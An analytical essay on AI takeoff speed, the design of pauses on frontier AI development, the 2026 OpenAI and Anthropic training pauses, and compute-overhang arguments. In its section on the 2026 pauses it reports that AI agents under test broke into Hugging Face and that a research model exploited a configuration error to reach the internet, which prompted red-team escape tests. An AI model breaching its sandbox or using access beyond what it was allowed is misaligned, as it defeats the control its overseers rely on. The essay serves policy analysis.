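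The two routes also depend on some of the same facts. If human-level intelligence needs far less computing than today's models use, automated researchers have more room to improve their own software, and a new method is more likely to make a large jump. If today's methods are already close to the best possible, both routes are less likely to be fast. The sceptical and short-timeline sets therefore change the speed of both routes together. A forecaster would need a specific reason to move the loop towards the short-timeline values while keeping the new method at the sceptical ones.

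### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the middle estimate of 14% for the one-year limit and changes one input at a time to its sceptical or short-timeline value, except that the first row changes *p* and *q* together and the last row changes all the speed inputs.

| Input changed | Sceptical value | Short-timeline value |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival (*p* and *q*) | 11% | 15% |
| Returns to research | 12% | 16% |
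| Computing for experiments | 12% | 17% |
| Success in time if research accelerates | 11% | 21% |
| Success in time if research doesn't accelerate | 12% | 16% |
| Success in time with a new method | 10% | 16% |
| All five speed inputs | 4% | 37% |

Disagreement about speed affects the result far more than disagreement about arrival. In all three sets, AI is more likely than not to match expert researchers in time, so raising *a* further can't add much. A much lower *a* would still matter. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's answers imply only about a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2045. Using that as *a*, with the middle *f*, would give about a 6% chance of a fast takeoff.

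The most important single input is whether accelerating research would produce superintelligence within a year. It is also one of the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how much better than an expert-level system a superintelligence would have to be. The AI Futures Project found something similar when it compared two forecasters' dates for automated coding. Changing the time horizon's present doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 pushed back one forecaster's date from June to October 2028. Switching to the other forecaster's estimate of the time horizon required for automated coding delayed it another 14 months, to December 2029.

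The choice of time limit affects the estimate more than any single input. Allowing two years raises the middle estimate from 14% to 25%. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore differ by 11 percentage points because only one of them counts an 18-month takeoff as fast.

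## What a pause on current architectures would stop

The estimates so far assume that nobody pauses AI development. Whether a pause would raise or lower them depends on what it stops. People use "pause" to mean anything from one company postponing one training run to a worldwide halt to AI research.

A pause on current architectures would apply to large transformer-based models, which take enormous compute to train, and to the agents that run on them. Progress in AI also depends on chips, algorithms, data and research on rival methods, and all four would keep advancing under some kinds of pause.

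### What each kind of pause leaves running

When a company delays a single training run, its researchers keep testing ideas on smaller models, its suppliers keep delivering chips, and its competitors keep training.

A cap on training compute forbids runs above a set number of FLOP. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, holding compute fixed would remove a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

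Better efficiency also weakens a fixed cap over time. Suppose a model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today and the cap is 10^26. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues' results imply for the largest models, developers could train an equally good model under the cap in two and a half years. At 1.5-fold, the rate for small models, they would need almost six. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain its effect. Even then, it would restrict only methods that need a lot of compute, and Byrnes's brain-like AI would use about one five-thousandth of the original cap.

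The effect of a ban on frontier language models depends heavily on its wording. If the law names the transformer, a developer could switch to a different kind of neural network and keep its chips, data and staff. A law covering any system with similar abilities would also apply to rival methods, but only once they worked well enough for someone to notice. Lawmakers must also decide whether people can keep using existing models.

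A limit on automated AI research restricts how much AI systems may contribute to building their successors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities can rise within a given period, and consider ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one. Limiting automated research mainly affects the speed probability, *f*, because AI could still reach expert level on the same date, but developers couldn't put millions of copies to work on the next model.

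The broadest measures stop chip production or all AI research. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict some operations needed for training. Governments would have to separately control the training chips that data centres already own. Inference-only chips could also run AI agents that look for better algorithms, although one of the researchers says the chips could block any model that lacks approval.

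| Measure | Chips | Algorithms | Data | Rival methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company delays one training run | Keep advancing | Keep advancing, even at that company | Keep growing | Keep advancing |
| Cap on training compute | Keep advancing, perhaps with less demand | Keep advancing, with more work on efficiency | Keep growing | Free to advance below the cap |
| Ban on frontier language models | Advance more slowly if demand falls | Advance where they have other uses | Keep growing, with less collected for training | Free to advance, unless the ban covers all capable systems |
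| Limit on automated AI research | Keep advancing | Advance closer to the pace of human researchers | Keep growing | Advance, under the same limit |
| Halt to making training chips | Existing stock only | Keep advancing, with fewer large tests | Keep growing | Free to advance on existing chips |
| Halt to chip production and AI research | Stop | Stop where governments can enforce it | Text keeps growing, but few people prepare it for training | Stop, except in hidden projects |

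Data are the hardest input to stop, because people will keep writing and researchers will keep publishing regardless of what happens to AI. Algorithms are the next hardest, because a researcher can develop new ones with a few computers. Chips are the easiest to control, because they come from a small number of very expensive factories.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its training more than once in 2026. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one part of its training for two weeks: the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release.

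On September 20, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, so that it could fix the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, so the pause lasted less than two weeks.

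Anthropic's delay was longer but narrower. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model (the initial training on text). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. He says Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). No security incident had prompted the decision.

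Smaller research projects at Anthropic continued, and Amodei expects them to make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay in those jobs, the transfer could slow Anthropic more than the six weeks do.

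Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But Anthropic mentioned the delay in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so it probably did postpone something. Customers would not have noticed a pause, because Anthropic released two new models on November 9.

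### The proposals

Most proposals made in 2026 would slow AI development or prepare a way to slow it, and few would stop it. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026).

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reprints in *Import AI 467*. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they don't ask anyone to change the pace of development now.

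In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His November essay proposed US laws based on this idea. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the proposals: risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests with government power to block a model, independent evaluators inside the companies, minimum safety standards, and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

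The waiting period would affect a fast takeoff most directly. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. With three-month training runs, a 14-day wait would make each round of improvement only about 15% longer. A 60-day wait would matter much more if automation had cut training to a month, because each round would then take roughly three months instead of one. In the earlier example with an *r* of 1.39, that would roughly halve the number of times software efficiency doubles in the first two years.

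The previous model can keep doing research during the wait, though. Anthropic's version also exempts safety work, and the company itself decides which work counts as safety.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before it crosses each threshold. Regulators would first need an agreed way to measure intelligence above the human level.

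AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a more ambitious scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor calls the plan a temporary pause of frontier research, but AI keeps transforming the economy throughout. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, under which only 8% of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s. Plan A is therefore a limit on automated research. If it worked as intended, superintelligence would arrive well before the end of 2046, but the takeoff wouldn't be fast because it would follow a decade of controlled progress.

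*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* contrasts Plan A with a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that is closer to a complete pause. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research until people can develop superintelligence safely. The paper concedes that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

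Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. No such law exists yet, and Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The only pauses to study are therefore the short ones companies imposed on themselves.

### Why weeks reveal little about years

The effect of a six-week delay is too small to see in the available measurements. If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay leaves a model with a horizon about a fifth shorter than it would have had. Ordinary variation between models would hide a difference of that size, since the measured horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only months apart.

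How people respond to a pause also depends on how long they expect it to last. Nobody changes fields because a training run is delayed by two months, and engineers can spend that time preparing for the run. If the pause lasts for years, they run out of things to prepare. A young researcher who expects a five-year ban on language models has a strong reason to learn something else.

Investors, too, would react very differently to a ban that left Anthropic with nothing new to sell until 2032 than they did to the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Investors evidently didn't think the delay would harm the business much.

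Finally, each of these pauses affected one company while its competitors kept working. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a year-long pause at one of them might delay the world's most capable model by only a few months.

### Where researchers and money could go

A pause of several years would give researchers time to switch to rival methods, and some probably would. If a ban displaced 5,000 researchers and 2% of them took up brain-like AI (both numbers are illustrative), that field would gain 100 person-years every year. Byrnes thinks getting from the first signs of general intelligence to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years. How many it would take to reach those first signs is unknown, but extra researchers would help there too.

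A pause that kept AI below the level of a human software engineer would also keep computing cheaper for rival researchers than it would otherwise be. Clark reports podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that a high-end chip able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. At that price, the ten chips Byrnes expects his method to need would cost $2.5 million a year instead of about $170,000.

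A cap on compute, like a fixed supply of chips, would lead more people to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. Some of those algorithms might also work at large scale. The objection is that companies already have a strong incentive to look for efficiency, because a method that halves the cost of training saves them money. If they have already been searching hard, they won't find much more under a cap.

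Small projects are also difficult to police. At 10^15 FLOP a second per chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 chips about 12 days, while a run of 10^22 FLOP takes ten chips the same time. Inspectors can find the larger run from its electricity use alone, but they would have to watch every university department and start-up to find the smaller one. As algorithms improve, small runs will produce more capable models.

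Work could also move to countries outside the agreement. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the United States has a 12-month lead and pauses alone for three years. If Chinese companies kept up their present pace, they would end the pause two years ahead of where the American companies stopped. The world's most advanced AI would then be only one year behind where it would have been without a pause.

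The result depends on whether Chinese developers could keep up that pace on their own. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself. Following is usually easier than leading because the leader has already shown which ideas work. If Chinese companies advanced at half their present pace, they would finish the three years six months past the American position, and the world's most advanced AI would be two and a half years behind where it would have been without a pause. A US-only pause could therefore achieve anywhere from a third to most of its intended delay. An agreement that included China would remove most of this uncertainty, and Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause under such an agreement.

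### What could slow the rival methods

A ban on language models could also reduce funding for rival methods. Investors put money into AI largely because language models earn it back. Suppose AI receives 100 units of funding and rival methods get 1% of it. If a ban cuts the total to 20, rival methods need a 5% share to receive as much as before. Investors who have lost heavily on one kind of AI may be reluctant to fund another, particularly if they expect governments to ban that too once it works.

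If the ban covered existing models, rival researchers would also lose their AI assistants. If the 1.4- to 2-fold productivity gains in METR's 2026 survey are accurate, a field without assistants would need 40% to 100% more people to keep up its pace, and even more if researchers duplicate one another's work.

A ban on only new models would leave today's assistants in place, so researchers working on rival methods would lose only the improvements that later models would have brought. That loss would grow over time, from a somewhat better assistant in 2027 to perhaps automated experts by 2035. A long pause could therefore delay a rival method considerably, even if researchers kept all the tools they already had.

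How much the assistants matter to the search for the brain's learning method depends on what they do well. Clark recalls that when Anthropic tried to automate part of its safety research, the agents did well only after a person gave them promising directions to pursue. OpenAI, however, used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Without the assistants, a person looking for the method would lose help with programming and mathematics, but today's AI couldn't have done much to choose the right idea. If the main obstacle is a missing idea, taking away the assistants won't delay the discovery much.

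### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful measure of whether a pause was diverting work to rival methods or slowing them would be how fast training becomes more efficient below a compute cap. If the annual gain rose from 2.5-fold to 4-fold after the cap took effect, the diverted work would clearly be producing results. A fall towards 1.5-fold would suggest that the earlier gains had depended on scale.

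Funding and staff numbers for rival methods would also help, if they are absolute figures rather than shares. If total investment fell by 80%, brain-like AI could triple its share and still receive 40% less money than before. The best evidence that work had moved abroad would be chip sales and large training runs in countries outside the agreement.

Anthropic could already use its 14-day rule to estimate how much a better assistant increases researchers' output. The rule lets safety researchers use the newest model two weeks before capabilities researchers can, so the company could compare how much each group's output changes in that time. The estimate would be rough, because two weeks is short and the groups do different work, but the company could repeat the comparison with every new model.

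Until somebody collects this evidence, the design of a pause is the best guide to its effects. A cap on compute would leave the AI assistants, the revenue and most of the researchers, so it would probably speed up work on efficiency and on methods that need few chips. A ban that also withdrew existing models would probably slow work on most rival methods, at least for the first few years. A small group with a good idea and enough money for ten chips is the most likely exception, because it depends least on the funding and assistants that the ban would remove.

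## Estimating how far progress would jump when a pause ends

An overhang is unused compute or know-how that would let AI capabilities rise quickly once a limit is gone. Critics of a pause argue that it would create one. Their argument has three premises:

1. Chips and ideas keep accumulating during the pause.
2. The pause ends suddenly.
3. Developers can quickly turn the accumulated chips and ideas into more capable models.

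If all three are true, AI improves faster after the pause than it would have without one. Even a full catch-up only brings AI to the level it would have reached without the pause, so an overhang doesn't make superintelligence arrive earlier. But it could squeeze several years of progress into one, which would raise the speed probability, *f*, if that progress included the step from expert-level research to superintelligence.

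### The argument in 2023

The argument became popular in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model and some researchers were calling for a moratorium. Opponents pointed out that most proposals would stop work on software but not hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years, and developers could use the whole gain as soon as the pause ended. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but the opponents doubted governments would manage it.

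Sam Altman used a related argument that year to justify developing AI quickly, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The argument is that if the best models always need most of the world's chips, no breakthrough can suddenly put thousands of such models to work. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Altman then rushed to build far more hardware, which makes an overhang larger.

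In a simple mathematical model from the same debate, stopping work on software delays an explosive takeoff but makes it faster. The model measures capability as the sum of the logarithms of spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and assumes that the takeoff starts when the total crosses a fixed level. If software has contributed less by then, hardware and spending must have contributed more. The takeoff is faster because it starts with more chips and with more improvements still to find in software, which can improve fastest. The model's author chose the numbers for illustration and warned that the work might be wrong in important ways.

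Present growth rates give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose a takeoff needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, the supply of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Without a pause, the takeoff starts after about four years. If research stops for the first three years while chip production continues, the takeoff starts 17 months later than it would have without the pause. Developers then start it with 5.6 times as much computing power. Their software is 5.6 times less efficient, so it has that much more room to improve before it reaches the same ceiling.

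By the critics' own figures, a three-year pause would have made chips only 2.3 times as cost-effective. But since 2023, companies have increased the number of chips much faster than engineers have improved them. AI also does much more of the research now, so a larger stock of chips could speed up research as well as train a bigger model.

### What three years would add

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarises data from Epoch AI. At that rate, it would be 36 times as large after three years, or between 20 and 69 times as large using the 90% interval for the annual rate (2.7 to 4.1). If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it would grow 27-fold in the same period. Developers could then leave a three-year pause with about 970 times (36 × 27) the effective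 compute they had at the start.

That calculation assumes that the pause slows only the training of large models. The table relaxes this assumption in several ways. Its last column converts each total into years of ordinary progress, with one year equal to a 9.9-fold increase in effective compute (3.3 times 3).

| During a three-year pause | Chips | Efficiency | Combined | Years of ordinary progress |
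|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research keep their pace | 36 | 27 | 970 | 3.0 |
| Sales of new computing power grow 2.5-fold a year | 17 | 27 | 470 | 2.7 |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 4.5 | 27 | 120 | 2.1 |
| Spending on chips falls by half | 2.7 | 27 | 74 | 1.9 |
| Research stops, chips keep their pace | 36 | 1 | 36 | 1.6 |
| Chip production stops, research keeps its pace | 1 | 27 | 27 | 1.4 |
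| Spending on chips stays flat, efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 4.5 | 3.4 | 15 | 1.2 |

The second row uses newer data from Epoch AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) reports that the computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. To convert sales into a total stock of computing power, the table starts from an estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock tripled in 2025. The rows with flat or lower spending also use Epoch AI's figure that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The 1.5-fold rate in the last row is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for small models, which might apply if researchers couldn't test their ideas at large scale.

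The estimate in the row for a halt to chip production is slightly too low, because some chips would still be uninstalled, in warehouses and half-finished data centres. By the end of 2025, companies had bought computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. Installing the rest would raise the computing power in use by 25% to 67%.

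The speed of progress after a pause depends on how quickly developers use what accumulated during it. If they use a three-year backlog in one year, while ordinary progress continues, that year brings four years' worth of progress. If they take three years, progress is twice as fast as usual for those three years.

### Whether chips would keep accumulating

The 36-fold growth in the first row combines a 16-fold increase in company spending with an improvement in value for money of about 2.2-fold over three years. A pause would threaten the increase in spending, which accounts for most of the growth.

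*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a reply written in August 2023, mainly argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that advances AI. Companies would invest less in designing chips, building factories and developing software tools, and fewer people would enter the field. A sharp jump is plausible only if a pause holds back one input while all the others keep growing. The reply also treats the overhang as a secondary effect, so anyone who thinks it makes a pause harmful must show that it outweighs the direct effect, which is delay.

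The reply is persuasive for a ban that takes existing models off the market, but less so for a cap on training that lets companies keep selling what they have. In 2026 those companies couldn't get enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% during the year, and its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Customers would therefore keep paying for new chips for some time after training stopped.

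That shortage also makes the accumulated chips less useful for a jump, because they would already be in use. A developer that wanted them for a training run would have to outbid the customers using them or give those customers less computing. And existing models get better results when they can use more computing per question, so some of the progress would happen during the pause instead of after it.

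The world's supply of chips also limits individual training runs. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or 125-fold in three years. If the world's stock of chips grew only 36-fold in that time, a company that wanted to return to the trend would need 3.5 times its old share, unless it trained for longer or moved chips from other work. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it would need roughly 35% to 50%. If spending on chips had stayed flat during the pause, OpenAI would need more chips than exist.

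Gloor (2023), in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes a ramp-up phase, in which developers can still multiply their spending on training, from a later phase in which they already spend as much as they are willing to. If transformative AI arrives during the ramp-up, its developers have a large overhang of spare compute whether or not anyone paused. In that case, faster progress beforehand mostly makes the takeoff start sooner and hardly slows it down. The overhang argument against a pause therefore works only if transformative AI arrives after the ramp-up.

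Spare capacity was large at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Running all of them for 90 days at an illustrative 40% of their peak speed would provide about 5×10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as the largest known training run used.

But the ramp-up can't last much longer. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and their supply keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. Gloor's objection is therefore strongest for a takeoff in the next few years. A pause could add more to the overhang before a takeoff in the 2030s, when developers may have little room left to expand.

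### How suddenly a pause would end

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress only if developers can catch up after it ends suddenly or after they evade it. A limit might end suddenly because the law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or the government panics about a rival country's progress. If the limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, what developers could do without it doesn't matter.

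Governments rarely remove a restriction all at once. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) points out that the coalition that won a temporary ban usually still exists when the ban is about to expire, while the industry that opposes it has less money than before. Governments therefore tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. But a country that believed a rival was cheating might suddenly abandon a treaty.

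Regulators can also reduce the jump by raising the limit gradually. Suppose a three-year cap has left training compute at 1/125 of its old trend, which keeps rising fivefold a year. If regulators then raise the cap tenfold every year, developers halve the gap each year and return to the trend in about seven years. With efficiency also tripling each year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year instead of 15-fold, which makes progress only about 26% faster. If regulators instead removed the cap all at once and developers could use the whole backlog immediately, the first year's progress would be 2.8 times the usual amount.

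Gradual removal only works if governments can still enforce the cap. In the hypothetical case above, they would have to enforce it for ten years in total, while more and more organisations acquired enough chips to exceed it.

### Catching up or only starting again

Stein-Perlman describes two extremes for what could happen once developers resume training. In one, technology follows an underlying curve, and developers jump back to it as soon as they can. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause delays everything afterwards by three years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

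Money and chips alone wouldn't have let a developer train a GPT-4-sized model well in 2018, because researchers hadn't yet worked out many of the necessary methods. Stein-Perlman also argues that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a team that had completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, because engineers learn what breaks at each scale.

A pause would also weaken several feedback loops. Better models bring in revenue, attract researchers, speed up programming and generate data for the next model. A developer that hasn't released a new model for three years has missed those benefits, even if its chips have improved. Stein-Perlman doubts that engineers who normally build larger training runs would switch to finding better algorithms. If that is right, algorithmic efficiency wouldn't grow faster under a cap than before.

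Building chip factories and data centres also takes years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Crusoe, a data-centre builder, aimed to expand its site in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began. Meta expects its Hyperion cluster to take four to five years. If construction continued during a pause, the buildings would be ready when the pause ended. If construction stopped, developers would need years to rebuild the pipeline, so the overhang couldn't cause a jump within months.

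Once the buildings exist, installing the chips can be quick. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The design of the pause also matters, because developers couldn't train large models on the new chips if factories had switched to the inference-only chips that some researchers proposed in October 2026.

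*Against "argument from overhang risk"* takes all this as evidence that developers couldn't use up a meaningful overhang within months. Many steps depend on earlier ones, so extra money and chips can't make them all happen at once. This argument is reasonable for people training ever-larger models by hand, but weaker if developers have spent the pause preparing or if automated engineers can do much of the work.

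For a three-year cap that leaves existing models on sale, a central guess is that the first year afterwards brings about two years' worth of progress. This assumes that spending on chips stays flat, which leaves a backlog of 2.1 years, and that developers turn half of that backlog into capability in the first year. The one-half figure is a judgment. If developers used none of the backlog, progress would resume at its ordinary rate. If the first row of the table were right and they used all of it, they would make four years' worth of progress in that year.

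### Forecasts with slower growth in compute

Nobody has observed a long pause, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what happens to METR's time horizons if compute grows more slowly. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, but not from researchers' labour. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons.

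They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. A model with a 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the simple trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows.

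To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available language models, each built with the same algorithms at every size. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. The gains seemed slightly smaller for larger models, and when the researchers allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

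In the model, if all growth in compute stops, algorithms soon stop improving too, so no backlog of ideas accumulates. In a version that adds human researchers, halving the growth in compute still cuts the growth in time horizons by about 45%. By the same arithmetic, stopping the growth in compute entirely would leave only about a tenth of the usual progress. If so, the 27-fold gain in efficiency in the table's row for a halt to chip production would be far too high.

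A cap on individual training runs is different, because companies could still use new chips for smaller experiments. Ideas would accumulate along with chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon grows in proportion to effective compute raised to the power of 0.454, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Starting from 12 hours, the backlogs in the table would have these effects:

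| Backlog of effective compute | Increase in time horizon | New time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 3.4-fold | about 40 hours |
| 120-fold | 8.8-fold | about 105 hours |
| 970-fold | 23-fold | about 270 hours |

Even the largest of these increases leaves the horizon at less than two months of full-time work. But the formula is based on the trend up to 2025, when progress was slower. It implies about 4.5 doublings of the horizon from a 970-fold increase in compute, while a doubling every four months would produce nine in three years. Something besides the compute in this model has made recent progress faster, possibly reinforcement learning. If it kept improving during the pause, the jump could be larger.

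Estimates of algorithmic progress are even less certain. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold rate in the table, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Compounded over three years, that range becomes a gain of between about sevenfold and 50,000-fold, which is too wide to support a precise figure for the overhang.

METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons somewhat and companies partly making up for this by investing more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues rule out most of that compensation by assuming in their main model that labour can't replace experiments. They also exclude an acceleration driven by software alone, so their forecasts apply only until automated researchers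 can speed up progress on existing chips.

### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs and some well-known bans and found no clear example of a technology in which progress stopped for an outside reason, an important input kept improving, and progress then quickly returned to the old trend.

The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but it also led to the development of jet engines. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they never quite returned to the earlier trend before progress stopped again. Few people were spending much money on record-breaking cars, so nobody had a strong reason to use jet engines sooner, whereas AI companies would start preparing long before a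 pause ended.

Progress in optical cables did return to its old trend after a pause, but the pause had a technical cause. Moving from the third generation to the fourth required three changes at once, while most earlier steps had required only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as engineers exhausted one design and developed another. These cases are evidence that a new method can cause a burst of progress, but not about the effects of a ban.

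The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while other industries became more productive. If those gains had created an overhang, alcohol should have become much cheaper once the ban ended. AI Impacts couldn't find reliable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a large fall in cost.

The ban on genetic engineering experiments, for example, never fully ended. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). The Asilomar conference replaced the ban with strict guidelines in 1975. Some of those guidelines have since been loosened, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

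Nuclear power shows that even people who want to remove restrictions rarely expect a full return to the earlier trend. American reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Advocates say lighter regulation could make reactors about ten times cheaper. If the potential for cheaper reactors had kept growing at the old rate despite the rules, lifting them would make reactors about a million times cheaper.

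Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested a better candidate for an overhang, the Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving. One reader counted each small carrier as 30% of a large one and found that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. AI Impacts' researcher replied that the available naval tonnage data are wrong by a factor of ten in places, and that the pattern appears for the United States and perhaps Italy but not for the other great powers. The war also explains the increase better than the end of the treaty does. But a country that abandons an AI treaty because of a military threat might behave similarly.

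An overhang can form without a ban. A new use for existing equipment can spread much faster than the equipment did. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because millions of people already had computers and modems.

These cases are weak evidence, because governments have rarely stopped an important technology and then fully released it, which partly explains the lack of clear examples. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog adds that progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas AI might depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. The roughly twofold gain from better chips over three years would happen even during a pause, but the 16-fold gain from higher spending depends on frontier AI continuing. The history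 is a reason to expect less than full catch-up, and it fits the guess that developers would use only part of the backlog in the first year.

### Before and after research is automated

The effects of a pause depend heavily on whether AI can already do AI research when the pause ends. If people still do most of the research, extra chips let them run more experiments and train larger models but don't add researchers, so progress jumps and then returns to roughly its old rate. If AI can do the research, the extra chips can also run more AI researchers.

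In their reply to Altman, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training a model takes many more chips than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the developer can run many copies on the same chips. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight, which would allow 1,250 copies at once. With 36 times as many chips of the same kind, OpenAI could run 45,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even an AI that needed a large part of the world's compute might soon find algorithms that needed far less. Using all the chips as soon as they're made therefore wouldn't reliably prevent a fast takeoff.

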